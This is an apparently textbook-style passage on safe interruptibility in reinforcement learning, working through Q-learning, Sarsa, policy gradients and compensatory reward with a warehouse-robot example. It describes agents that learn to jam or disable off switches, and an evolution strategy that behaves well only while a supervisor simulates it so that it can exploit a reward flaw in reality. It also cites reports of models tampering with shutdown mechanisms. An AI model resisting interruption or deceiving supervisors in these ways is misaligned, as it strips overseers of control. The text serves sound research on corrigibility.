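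Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes, which is *return* on half its visits. Its value for going out is 0.9 × (0.5 × 4.60 + 0.5 × 3.60) = 3.69, compared with 4.00 for sorting. These are the values of the interrupted task, so recording the interruption as an action doesn't change what Sarsa learns.

Q-learning and Sarsa can diverge after a single update. Suppose both tables contain the correct dry-weather values, the learning rate is 0.1, and the robot goes out just as the operator signals. Q-learning's result for the step is 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74, which leaves its entry for going out unchanged. Sarsa's is 0.9 × 4.26 = 3.84, which lowers its entry for going out from 4.74 to 4.65. The entry for sorting is 4.66, so after one forced return, Sarsa's table rates staying in above going out.

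Q-learning succeeds partly because the kind of interruption has changed. If a person carried the robot in, Q-learning would also converge to 3.69 and 4.00.

The difference matters more if the robot can jam its off switch. Suppose jamming takes one step, gives no reward and works permanently. The robot can then carry boxes without interruption, so jamming is worth 0.9 × 4.74 = 4.26. With Sarsa, this is more than the 4.00 from always sorting, so the robot has a reason to jam the switch. Jamming is worth less than going out at once with Q-learning, which values going out at 4.74 because by its estimates the switch doesn't reduce the robot's reward.

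This reduces the Q-learning robot's reward. While the rain continues, its policy of always going out yields 2.37, whereas sorting would yield 4.00, and its learning algorithm will never correct the policy.

The general proof for Q-learning follows the same reasoning. Once the agent has taken a given action in a given state, the reward and the next state don't depend on who chose the action. Interruptions change how often the agent updates each entry in its table, but if it updates every entry infinitely often, the table still converges to the values of the intended task. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) calls an update rule with this kind of independence *neutral*.

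### One changed line in Sarsa

Sarsa fails to be neutral only because its update includes the agent's next action, and the operator may have forced that action. Orseau and Armstrong's variant, *Safe Sarsa*, draws an action from the agent's own policy instead and uses its value in the update:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from π.

Safe Sarsa takes a′ from the robot's own policy, so the agent may never carry it out. When the operator signals, the robot returns, but a′ is almost always *carry*. The learned value of going out is therefore 4.74, the same as for Q-learning.

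Occasionally the draw is a random exploratory action. Safe Sarsa therefore still takes account of the agent's own exploration, which Q-learning ignores. This difference disappears as the exploration dies away, and both algorithms converge to the same table whatever the schedule of θ, provided the agent still tries every action often enough. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether every algorithm can be repaired this easily. Their example is policy search, which adjusts the policy directly.

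### How slowly θ has to rise

In the calculation above, θ could have been 1 from the start. The robot couldn't see the signal, so what it learned about carrying boxes on dry visits applied to wet ones too.

Now suppose the robot can see the signal. The outside state splits into two, one with the signal on and one with it off, each with its own table entries. If θ is 1, the robot never carries a box while the signal is on, so its entry for doing so keeps its initial value. If that value is 0, returning has the highest entry in this state. Q-learning then values going out at 3.69 and sorting at 4.00, so the full bias is back.

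If θ is slightly below 1, the robot sometimes disobeys the signal, carries a box in and earns a reward of 1. After enough of these trips, the entry for carrying reaches 5.26 in both states, and the robot prefers to go out. It can learn what it would do without interruptions only by disobeying some of them.

The escapes can become rarer as long as they never stop. Orseau and Armstrong give a schedule for an ε-greedy agent that counts its visits to each state. On the nth visit, its exploration rate is c/√n and θ is 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants above 0 and no greater than 1. With m actions available, the chance that the agent tries any particular one on that visit is at least

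(1/m) × (c/√n) × (c′/√n) = cc′ / (mn).

The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, which guarantees that the agent tries the action infinitely often. If the chances shrank like 1/n², their sum would be finite, and the agent might never try an action again after a few attempts.

With c′ = 1, θ reaches 0.9 after 100 visits to a state and 0.99 after 10,000. A second schedule, which doesn't need separate counts, sets θ to 1 − c′/log t. With c′ = 1, the agent still disobeys about one signal in fourteen after a million steps, and θ would take more than 10^43 steps to reach 0.99. A smaller c′ makes the agent more obedient from the start but gives it fewer chances to learn.

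El Mhamdi and colleagues call this convergence really slow and explain that it is meant for the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt at every step. They expect faster schedules to work in practice. Disobeying once may also do limited damage, because the agent draws again at each step. If θ is 0.9 and the operator keeps the button pressed, the chance that the robot disobeys twice in a row is 1%.

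That offers little protection to a robot one step from a cliff. Orseau and Armstrong recommend interruption for robots whose behaviour might have irreversible consequences, but their proofs require the agent to keep trying the actions that the operator wants to prevent. A designer who needs the stop button to work every time can set θ to 1, but then the guarantee about learning no longer holds in general.

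### A universal agent

Q-learning and Sarsa rely on tables, which limits them to small problems. Orseau and Armstrong also consider a far more general learner, adapted from an agent in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011). Lattimore and Hutter designed that agent for every *deterministic computable environment*, meaning any world in which a computer program could work out each observation and reward exactly from the agent's actions.

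The agent has a list of all such programs and follows the best policy for the first one that agrees with everything the agent has observed so far. When that program makes a wrong prediction, the agent moves on to the next one that fits. The true environment is on the list, so the agent changes programs only a finite number of times.

The agent could still settle on a wrong program if it never did anything that would reveal the error. To prevent this, it explores by starting a run of about log t random actions with probability 1/t at each time t. The runs get longer over time, so they eventually become long enough to expose any error that the agent could reveal in a fixed number of steps.

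Interruptions can cut these runs short. An exploratory run of k steps avoids interruption with probability at least (1 − θ)ᵏ, which becomes very small as θ approaches 1. Orseau and Armstrong compensate by having the agent explore more often, with a probability that shrinks like 1/√t instead of 1/t, and they set θ to 1 − 1/log(t + 1).

The proof has two parts. The first supposes that the agent has settled on a program that keeps losing it reward. Some fixed-length sequence of actions would then expose the mistake. The chance of taking exactly those actions without interruption shrinks slowly enough that the agent would eventually take them and discard the program. The agent must therefore end up with a program whose best policy loses no reward on average. The second part shows that the agent explores rarely enough to follow that policy nearly all the time. Together, the two parts show that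 the agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense.

The extra exploration allows θ to rise at a tolerable pace. At the original exploration rate, θ would have to be 1 − 1/log(log t), which is about 0.62 after a million steps, compared with 0.93 for the modified agent.

However, nobody can build this agent. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no computable agent can be even weakly optimal in all these environments. For any computable agent, there is a computable environment that predicts the agent's next action and gives a reward of 1 for any other action. They also show that, for any computable discount function, no agent, computable or not, can be strongly optimal in all these environments.

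### What the proofs assume

The theorems about Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume a finite MDP in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The learning rates for each state-action pair must add up to infinity, so that the agent never stops learning. Their squares must have a finite sum, so that random results average out. A rate of 1/n on the nth update satisfies both conditions, but a constant rate of 0.1 fails the second.

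This is awkward for agents that keep learning because their surroundings change, since they often need a learning rate that doesn't shrink to zero. With a constant rate, Q-learning would still use the highest entry after a forced return, so its estimates should stay near the right values if the world changes slowly. But the theorem only covers a world that doesn't change.

The guarantee also holds only in the limit. In the warehouse, the operator's signals halve the number of boxes the robot carries per trip, so the robot needs about twice as many trips to learn the value of carrying. If training ends early, the robot may still prefer to sort, which is not a failure under the definition.

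The assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other rules out irreversible mistakes. The universal agent doesn't need this assumption, but only because its optimality is always judged from whatever state it has reached. As Lattimore and Hutter point out, an agent that walks into a terrible state with no way out then counts as optimal, since no policy could do better from there.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that become optimal in every computable environment, including those that involve chance. They show that if the true environment doesn't offer near-maximal reward forever, such an agent will, with probability 1, either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so, because it has to keep trying everything. Orseau and Armstrong's agent covers a narrower class of environments,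 but it also takes ever longer runs of random actions, so it would probably fare no better. Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving exploration to a mentor. The agent is then no longer guaranteed to become optimal, only to do at least as well as the mentor in the long run.

Both theorems also concern a single learner. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Adam often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, even though nobody has interrupted it. Using a safely interruptible algorithm in each car would not solve the problem, because Bob's car observes the effects of Adam's interruptions as part of the traffic.

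El Mhamdi and colleagues replace the original definition with one for several learners. It requires that the agents keep exploring and that interruptions not affect how they update their values. They prove that a neutral update rule is enough if every agent sees all the others' actions. If each agent sees only its own actions, the rule can fail even in a simple game with one state, because the agents learn from their partners' interrupted behaviour.

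### When a person picks up the robot

The most restrictive assumption for the warehouse is that the robot could have performed the interruption itself. An operator can override the robot's choice between carrying and returning, because the robot can do both. But when a person lifts the robot and carries it through the door, none of the robot's own actions would have done the same thing. The robot tried to carry a box and ended up inside with nothing. However the designer labels that event, it is part of how the environment responded to the robot's action.

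Orseau and Armstrong's opening example is of this kind, so Q-learning would learn to sort in that warehouse. Their theorem applies only after the designer replaces the rescue with a remote command and gives the robot a way to drive back.

Leike and colleagues point out the same distinction in their off-switch gridworld. An interruption there freezes the robot, but they note that the proposed solution depends on overriding the agent's action. A designer could often get a similar pause by adding a *wait* action and forcing the robot to take it.

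The log also has to record the action the robot executed. If the robot chooses to carry a box, the operator forces it to return, and the log still records *carry*, then Q-learning treats the event as a failed attempt to carry and acquires the usual bias. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) builds this requirement into its version of Q-learning, in which the agent specifies a policy and then observes which action occurred. If the algorithm recorded the action from before the override, the override would become part of the world's dynamics, and the agent would learn to account for it.

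Some interruptions, such as moving a robot to a repair bay or removing its battery, do not correspond to any of the agent's actions. For these, *Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes changing what the agent observes. When the operator presses the button, the learner's inputs switch to a simulation in which the robot is still where it was, while the real robot moves away. In a small gridworld, an agent that people could interrupt during training learned to take a detour to disable the button. With the simulation in place, it learned to stay at the rewarding cell. The method needs a simulator accurate enough to replace the real world, which is hard to build outside a gridworld.

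### The claim about very capable agents

Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and others had argued that a highly intelligent agent might resist shutdown because shutdown would reduce its expected reward. Orseau and Armstrong offer their universal agent as a "counter-example". It learns to do well in any deterministic computable world, yet they conclude that it will not try to stop a human operator from repeatedly forcing it to behave suboptimally.

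This refutes the strong claim that any agent capable of learning so much must also learn to resist interruption. But the agent is indifferent because its plans leave interruptions out. Each program on its list predicts how the world responds to an action, and the agent plans as if it will carry out every action it chooses. An interruption comes between the choice and the action, so none of the programs describes it. However many interruptions the agent observes, it still plans as if there will be no more.

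The original worry is about agents that do include shutdown in their plans. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) trace it to maximising expected utility itself, which gives many kinds of rational agent a strong incentive to preserve themselves. Orseau and Armstrong's two-state example supports this, since the agent that earned the most under interruption avoided the state where interruptions happened.

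Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, objects that the method changes only what an agent learns after an interruption. An agent that foresees its first shutdown can act before it has any interruption to learn from. This matters most for a permanent shutdown, after which the agent has no further experience. Yudkowsky loosely describes the mechanism as an update in which the agent behaves as though it had received the reward it expected. That is closer to Armstrong's compensatory reward, but the objection holds for either mechanism.

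He adds that a sufficiently advanced agent that knew about its interruptibility code would have no reason to keep it. Arbital's *Utility indifference* makes a similar point about any shutdown function that programmers build into an agent that can rewrite itself. In Orseau and Armstrong's mathematics, the agent can't remove such code because it affects the world only through its actions, which can't change θ or I. Leike and colleagues observe that real agents are programs running on computers, which are part of the environment. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, sees this as the main limit of the 2016 result, which requires a set of states that excludes both the agent and the shutdown signals.

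*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers agents without that separation, in decision problems that contain a shutdown action. It lists five conditions for an agent that accepts correction, and proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five in every such problem if the agent simply maximises the discounted sum of its rewards. This is consistent with the 2016 theorem, whose agent doesn't maximise the reward it will actually receive. Together, the results suggest that a designer has to give up some reward maximisation to get an agent that accepts interruption.

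Even if its assumptions hold, the universal agent might disable its off switch. Weak optimality allows serious mistakes as long as they become rare, and one mistake could be enough to disable the switch. The agent could also do this by accident while exploring at random. Indifference to interruption doesn't give it any reason to protect the switch. If the quickest dry-weather route to the boxes ran over the cable to the stop button, a safely interruptible robot would still take that route.

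For these reasons the term "interruptibility" now often covers more than Orseau and Armstrong's property. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it to mean that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the controls for doing this. It advises developers to build these controls outside the agent's reasoning loop. The interruption scheme is compatible with that advice, since a separate supervising program could apply θ and I to the actions the learner proposes. Keeping the learner from interfering with that program is a separate engineering problem, and *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites evidence that some current models tamper with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

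## Which learning algorithms ignore interventions and which adapt to them

When an operator overrides the warehouse robot's actions, Q-learning and Safe Sarsa still learn the values of the intended task, while ordinary Sarsa learns to keep the robot indoors. Orseau and Armstrong left open how some other algorithms would respond. In 2021, Langlois and Everitt studied this question with a more general model of overrides and concluded that an algorithm's response depends on its *objective*, the condition its policy satisfies once learning has settled.

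### The policy chosen and the policy carried out

Their model, the *modified-action MDP*, is an ordinary MDP with one addition, a rule

P(a | π, s)

that gives the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. Langlois and Everitt call π the *virtual policy* and the resulting behaviour the *empirical policy*. Suppose the robot's virtual policy is to carry a box in whenever it is outside, and the operator sends it back on half its visits. Its empirical policy is then to carry a box half the time and return without one the other half.

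Orseau and Armstrong's interruption scheme for MDPs is one such rule. Another bans certain actions and scales up the probabilities of the rest. A rule can also depend on the whole policy, not only on what the agent would do in its present state. For example, a supervisor might examine the inner workings of an agent's neural network and let the agent act only if they look acceptable. The model also covers unintended changes, such as those caused by a worn motor or by errors from compressing a network to fit on a small chip.

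In all these cases, an action has the same consequences no matter who chose it. A person lifting the robot and carrying it indoors is therefore not an override in this model.

### Two ways to avoid an override

An agent that loses reward to overrides could steer toward states where overrides are rarer, by hiding from the supervisor or disabling its off switch. Langlois and Everitt say that an algorithm which favours such policies has an *adversarial state incentive*. The agent could also shape its policy so that the override doesn't apply, perhaps by making its network look harmless to an inspector. They call this an *adversarial policy incentive*. They also mention an earlier experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to fool the program that was filtering its actions.

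Langlois and Everitt draw the problem each algorithm solves as a diagram, with arrows from every quantity to those it affects, to find out which objectives create these incentives. The override rule can affect reward by two routes, one through the policy, because the agent learned that policy while the rule was in force, and one directly through the actions the agent carries out. The agent can gain reward by responding to the rule only if both routes lead to the same reward.

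The agent has a reason to shape its policy if the routes meet before the first has passed through a state, and a reason to steer if they meet at a state or later. Some algorithms solve a problem with no direct route, and these give the agent neither reason.

### Reward maximisation

The most direct objective is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted reward with the overrides in place. Evolution strategies and genetic algorithms optimize this objective. They test many versions of a policy, add up the reward each one earns, and make new versions from the best. They don't need a record of which action led to which state.

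The result is the best policy for the interrupted task, so the agent has reasons both to steer and to shape. In the stepwise version, always going out earns 2.37 when the operator sends the robot back on half its visits, always sorting earns 4.00, and jamming the switch before going out earns 4.26. An evolution strategy that searched well enough would find the jamming policy. Langlois and Everitt note that such search is fairly rare in reinforcement learning, because ignoring the structure of an MDP makes good policies much harder to find.

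### Bellman optimality

Q-learning aims at a table of values that satisfies

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)],

where R(s, a) is the expected reward, and E averages over the states s′ that might follow. The agent then takes the action with the highest value. Value iteration, which computes the table from a known model of the task, has the same objective.

This equation doesn't include the override rule, so its solution is the same as for the MDP without overrides. The agent therefore has no reason to steer or shape. This result extends Orseau and Armstrong's theorem about Q-learning from their interruption scheme to every override that a modified-action MDP can describe, including overrides that depend on the whole policy.

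The agent must still carry out every action in every state infinitely often, so the guarantee fails if a constraint permanently bans an action.

### Virtual and empirical policy value

Sarsa's update uses the value of the agent's next action. In an ordinary MDP there is only one candidate for that action, but with overrides it could come from either the virtual or the empirical policy.

Taking it from the virtual policy gives the *virtual policy value*:

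Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from π.

Virtual Sarsa, Langlois and Everitt's algorithm for this objective, makes the same change as Safe Sarsa and likewise ends up with the same table of action values as Q-learning. It gives the agent no reason to avoid overrides.

Ordinary Sarsa, which they call Empirical Sarsa, uses the action the agent actually carries out next. Its objective is the *empirical policy value*:

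Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from P(· | π, s′).

The agent then chooses the action with the highest value, assuming it will be able to carry that action out. Its policy therefore accounts for overrides on later steps, which gives it a reason to avoid them, but ignores any override on the current step. In the stepwise version, Sarsa keeps the robot indoors. If the robot ended up outside, it would still try to carry a box, because it values carrying at 4.60 and returning at 3.60.

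This mixture can make the objective impossible to satisfy. In one of Langlois and Everitt's examples, action 1 earns 2 and ends the episode, action 2 earns −2 and ends it, and action 3 earns 1 and lets the agent choose again. An override turns action 3 into action 2, but only if the policy always chooses action 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, action 3 is worth at least 2.8 to an agent that divides its choices between actions 1 and 3, so the agent should always choose action 3. Once it does, the override applies on the next step, and action 3 is worth 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8. Action 1 is now better, and no policy is stable. Empirical Sarsa is guaranteed to converge only if a solution exists.

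### A supervisor that simulates the agent

To separate the objectives, Langlois and Everitt built a small environment in which a supervisor overrides the agent in reality based on what it would do in a simulation. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in the simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the other one. It can complete the task honestly, for a reward of 0 in the simulation or 2 in reality, or exploit a flaw in the reward function for 1 point more. Before the agent acts in reality, the supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the agent exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces it to abort the real task, for a reward of −3.

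Four algorithms were trained for 10 million steps each, and all 100 runs of each algorithm ended with the same policy. The last column of the table can be calculated from the rewards and the 10% chance.

| Algorithm | First choice | In the simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
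| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa ignore the supervisor, who catches them whenever they reach the real task. Empirical Sarsa predicts that it would have to abort in reality, so it stays in the simulation. The evolution strategy needs far more training but learns to behave well in the simulation so that the supervisor will let it exploit the flaw in reality.

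An agent that chose reality and always completed the task honestly would earn a reward of 1.8. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa began with this policy because of how they broke ties, then learned policies that earned less.

Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are nonetheless the best of the four for a designer, because their open exploitation makes the flaw in the reward function easy to see. That benefit depends on the supervisor continuing to check. Both agents would actually exploit the flaw as soon as nobody stopped them.

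### Why "off-policy" is not the dividing line

Researchers often divide learning algorithms into *on-policy* methods, which learn the value of the behaviour the agent is following, and *off-policy* methods, which can learn the value of another behaviour, such as the best one. Q-learning is off-policy and Sarsa is on-policy. Leike and colleagues used this distinction to explain why Q-learning and Sarsa respond differently to interruptions, and El Mhamdi and colleagues described off-policy algorithms as good candidates for safe interruptibility.

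Langlois and Everitt reject the rule because it does not predict their results. They count Virtual Sarsa as on-policy, since it draws the next action from the agent's current policy, yet it learns the same values as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are also on-policy, but their results differ from Virtual Sarsa's and from each other's.

Virtual Sarsa is arguably an off-policy method, because it learns the value of the virtual policy rather than of the behaviour the agent carries out. If so, the distinction between on-policy and off-policy methods would correctly predict which of these four algorithms ignore overrides. It still wouldn't explain why an evolution strategy shapes its policy to satisfy the supervisor while Empirical Sarsa doesn't.

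The rule also fails for some off-policy algorithms. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses soft actor-critic, an off-policy method that trains one network to choose actions and another, the *critic*, to estimate their values. A *safety filter* checks each action the agent proposes and replaces unsafe ones before they reach the environment. The paper trains the critic on the filtered actions and shows that the critic then learns the value of the filtered policy, which is close to the empirical policy value.

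An algorithm's update rule is therefore a better predictor of how it will respond to interventions. The two most important details are which action the algorithm records for the current step and where it gets its estimate of what happens next.

### The off switch and the whisky

In 2017 Leike and colleagues tested neural-network agents in two small grids. In one, the off-switch environment, the agent can take a detour over a button that disables its interruptions. A safely interruptible agent should leave the button alone.

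The second environment contains a flask of whisky and a piece of gold. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the gold, which ends the episode. Drinking the whisky on the way earns 5 more points but raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so it acts at random most of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold. Here the designers want the agent to account for this change in its behaviour and walk around the flask.

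Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms, each with a small network, for a million steps. They used 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. *Rainbow* is a neural-network version of Q-learning. *A2C* is a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly, and it also uses a critic. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow did not. In the whisky environment, Rainbow drank the whisky, while a version of Rainbow with Sarsa's update avoided it. They did not test A2C there because it has no exploration rate for the whisky to change.

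Rainbow left the button alone only after Leike and colleagues changed the program to record the action the agent was forced to take during an interruption. For example, if the agent proposed to move left but the environment forced it up, into a wall, Rainbow had to record "up", because recording "left" would have brought back the usual bias.

Leike and colleagues also had to switch off a feature of Rainbow, which normally adds up the rewards from several real steps before it turns to its own estimates. Those steps include any random actions the agent took. With three steps, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky, so they used one step to keep the comparison clean. A designer who chose three steps for faster learning would also change how the agent responds to overrides, possibly without noticing.

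Langlois and Everitt repeated both tests in 2021 with agents that used tables instead of neural networks. They added a cell to the off-switch grid where the interrupted agent stays, so that interruptions would not depend on the past. They also shrank the whisky grid from six by three cells to four by two. Random steps do less harm in a small space, so they made those steps favor moving away from the gold. A drunk agent that tries to move right does so 19% of the time and moves left 36% of the time.

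| Learner | Tested by | Presses the button | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | Leike and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Rainbow with Sarsa's update | Leike and colleagues | Not reported | No |
| A2C | Leike and colleagues | Yes | Not tested |
| Q-learning | Langlois and Everitt | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Langlois and Everitt | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Langlois and Everitt | Yes | No |
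| Evolution strategy | Langlois and Everitt | Yes | No |

Among the algorithms tested in both environments, each one that did the right thing in one did the wrong thing in the other. Algorithms press the button and avoid the whisky because they allow for overrides, and an algorithm that ignores overrides in one environment also ignores them in the other.

A designer can get Q-learning to handle both cases correctly by logging the action carried out during an interruption but the action the agent intended after a drink. Q-learning then ignores the interruption but treats the effects of drinking as part of the environment, so it would leave the button alone and avoid the flask. This works only if the override depends only on the state and what the policy does in that state, so it wouldn't help with the supervisor who runs simulations. The designer must also decide in advance which changes to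 its behaviour the agent should ignore.

Langlois and Everitt's results are consistent across runs, but the paper gives the length of training as both 10 million and 100 million steps, and the number of runs as both 10 and 15. In the off-switch environment, agents using the decreasing learning rate that the theorems assume were extremely slow to learn how a permanent interruption affects reward, so Langlois and Everitt used a fixed rate of 0.1. Some Virtual Sarsa runs then switched back and forth between using the button and leaving it alone, and the average tendency to use it rose near the end of training. Langlois and Everitt think the fixed rate probably caused this.

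Q-learning should lose its indifference to interruptions that don't override the agent's actions, such as those that end the episode. Richard Möhn tested this with the cart-pole task, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, by ending the episode whenever the cart moved more than 1.0 units to the right. With interruptions, the cart's average position shifted left from −0.056 to −0.116 with a version of Sarsa, and from −0.074 to −0.160 with Q-learning. For a fair comparison, he left out everything the uninterrupted cart did after crossing the line. The direction of the shifts fits the theory, but they are small compared with the cart's normal spread of about 0.4 units. An earlier version of the experiment had also given quite different numbers on every run, and Möhn concluded that he had more questions than answers.

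### Policy gradients in the warehouse

Policy-gradient methods make an action more or less likely depending on the reward that follows. They are a form of policy search, the case that Orseau and Armstrong left open. The simplest, REINFORCE, is easy to work out by hand for the one-choice version.

Let x be the robot's preference for going outside. It goes out with probability

q = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ),

so x = 0 means even odds. After each run, the algorithm multiplies the reward by the rate at which a small increase in x would raise the logarithm of the probability of the action chosen. That rate is 1 − q for going out and −q for sorting. The product is the push on x, and the algorithm changes x by the push times the learning rate.

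A person carries the robot indoors on half its trips when it rains, and the algorithm keeps every run. At these even odds, the two rates are +0.5 and −0.5.

| What happens | Chance, always dry | Chance, rain on half the trips | Push on x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot goes out and brings a box in | 1/2 | 1/4 | +0.5 |
| Robot goes out and a person interrupts it | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Robot sorts | 1/2 | 1/2 | −0.3 |
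| Average push | +0.100 | −0.025 | |

The robot learns to go outside in dry weather and to sort in rain. An interrupted run has a reward of 0, so it doesn't change the robot's preference between the two. The preference for going outside falls because interruptions remove half of the updates toward it, while all the updates toward sorting remain.

Practitioners usually subtract a *baseline*, such as the average reward, from each reward to make the pushes less erratic. With rain, the average reward at even odds is 0.55. After subtracting it, an interrupted run pushes x down by 0.275 and a delivered box pushes it up by 0.225. Subtracting the baseline changes the individual pushes a lot, but their average is still −0.025.

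For any odds and any chance of interruption p, the average push is

q(1 − q) × [(1 − p) − 0.6].

The bracket is negative once p exceeds 0.4, the same threshold as for a robot that estimates the value of each job. The first factor makes recovery slow. If the robot goes outside on only 1% of its runs by the time the rain stops, the push toward going outside again is about 0.004, roughly a twenty-fifth of its size when the robot goes outside on half its runs.

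### Which action to record

In that calculation the interruption was part of the environment. Suppose instead that the operator overrides half of the robot's decisions to go out and makes it sort, which earns the usual reward of 0.6. The algorithm can record either the action the robot chose or the action it carried out.

| What the algorithm uses | Average push at even odds |
|---|---|
| The chosen action | +0.050 |
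| The executed action | −0.100 |
| The executed action, reweighted | +0.100 |

If the algorithm records the chosen action, a decision to go out earns 0.8 on average, because it sometimes leads to sorting. That is still more than 0.6, so the robot learns to go out, though only half as strongly as without overrides. But jamming the switch first would earn 0.9, so the robot also has a reason to jam it. When REINFORCE records the chosen action, it maximises the reward the robot actually receives, as an evolution strategy does.

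Recording the executed action works for Q-learning but fails here. Three runs in four now end in sorting, and each pushes x down by 0.3. Together they outweigh the upward push from the runs in which the robot goes out. The average push is also no longer well defined, because it depends on the baseline. Subtracting the average reward of 0.7 changes it from −0.100 to +0.075. The usual argument that a baseline makes no difference applies only if the recorded actions came from the robot's own policy, and here the robot sorted instead in half the runs where the policy chose to go out.

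A standard correction multiplies each push by the action's probability under the robot's policy, divided by its probability with overrides included. Going out gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.25 = 2, and sorting gets 0.5 / 0.75 = 2/3. The average push is then +0.100, the same as in dry weather, and an unjammed trip counts for its full reward of 1, so the robot gains nothing by jamming.

This reweighting corrects policy search for a single choice if the designer knows how likely the overrides are. Over a longer task, the weights for successive actions multiply, so a few runs can dominate the average. The correction is also impossible if the operator always prevents trips, because the algorithm then has no trips to reweight.

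Langlois and Everitt also tested the algorithms with an override that favoured whichever actions the policy made least likely. The agent could choose among three actions, which earned 1, 0 and −1. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best action, but the override reduced their average reward to −0.46. The evolution strategy put 65% of its probability on the worst action and earned 0.55. REINFORCE divided its choices almost evenly between the actions worth 1 and 0, and earned the least, −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work.

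### Neural networks and safety filters

Robotics researchers face the same question when they train networks with a safety filter. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) states the rule that the warehouse calculation illustrates: an on-policy algorithm must store the action the agent proposed rather than the filtered one, while an off-policy algorithm can store either.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training a critic on the executed action, because the critic would otherwise credit outcomes to actions that nobody carried out. The two recommendations are compatible because they apply to different parts of an agent. An agent that follows both can still adapt to interventions. For example, the critic in soft actor-critic was trained on executed actions and learned the value of the filtered policy.

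*FAITH* (2026), whose experiments include a humanoid robot, uses PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. It updates the policy with the probability of the proposed action and the rewards from filtered runs. The task reward has no safety term, but the paper says that training through the filter "lets the policy adapt to interventions". This matches the calculation with the chosen action.

Most of these researchers want the agent to adapt. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of correcting unsafe actions on a balancing pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms. Replacing unsafe actions worked best on average, and training improved further when the agent was also penalized each time the safety check intervened. Designers who add such a penalty are deliberately teaching the agent to avoid interventions. That may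 be what they want for a drone that should learn not to fly into walls, but it would be a poor way to train a robot not to interfere with its off switch.

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes the opposite problem. When a filter replaces the agent's action entirely, the executed action no longer depends on the policy, so the agent gets little information about how to avoid the next intervention. The paper treats this as a defect and replaces the sudden override with a smoother one. Orseau and Armstrong would have less reason to object to the missing information. But it does not guarantee that the agent will be indifferent to interventions, because the loss is most severe for algorithms that adjust the policy by tracing how small changes in the executed action affect its value. REINFORCE and PPO need only the reward and the probability of the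 proposed action, so they can still learn to avoid the filter.

An agent can also come to rely on interventions. *Safety Filtering While Training* warns that an agent may perform badly once its safety filter is removed, because it trained with the filter correcting its mistakes. For example, a car whose supervisor always brakes in time may never learn to brake for itself. The warehouse robot doesn't show this form of interruption bias. According to the paper, this reliance is harmless if the filter stays on permanently.

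*SafeExplorer* (2026) averages its policy gradient only over steps on which no recovery controller took over. One remaining bias is the statistical error from averaging over a varying number of steps, which the paper estimates at between 0.01% and 0.1% of the gradient on its simulated robots. This estimate does not measure the difference between the interrupted and the intended task.

Developers also train language models with policy-gradient methods, including PPO. If a supervising program stops some of a model's runs and the developer keeps those runs with a score of 0, the warehouse calculation is a reason to expect the model to do less of whatever was being stopped. The calculation doesn't show how large the effect would be in a network that shares what it learns across thousands of tasks. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, interrupting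 only one of them, and comparing how they behave without interruptions.

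## Paying the agent for the reward an interruption costs it

A designer can also leave the learning algorithm unchanged and give the agent extra reward equal to what it loses from each interruption. If an interrupted trip earned the warehouse robot as much as a finished one, rain would give it no reason to stay indoors. Unlike a higher reward for every box, this extra reward comes only with an interruption, so it doesn't change what the robot earns in dry weather.

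Orseau and Armstrong call this payment a *compensatory reward*. At the moment of interruption the agent receives

C = value it expected without the interruption − value it expects now,

where each value is the discounted total from that moment on. An interrupted agent usually still has some reward to come, so the payment should cover only the part it has lost.

### The right payment in the warehouse

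In the stepwise version, a robot that is about to carry a box in expects a reward of 1 now. One step later it will be Inside, with prospects worth V. If a person carries it in instead, it gets 0 now and has the same prospects one step later. The payment is therefore

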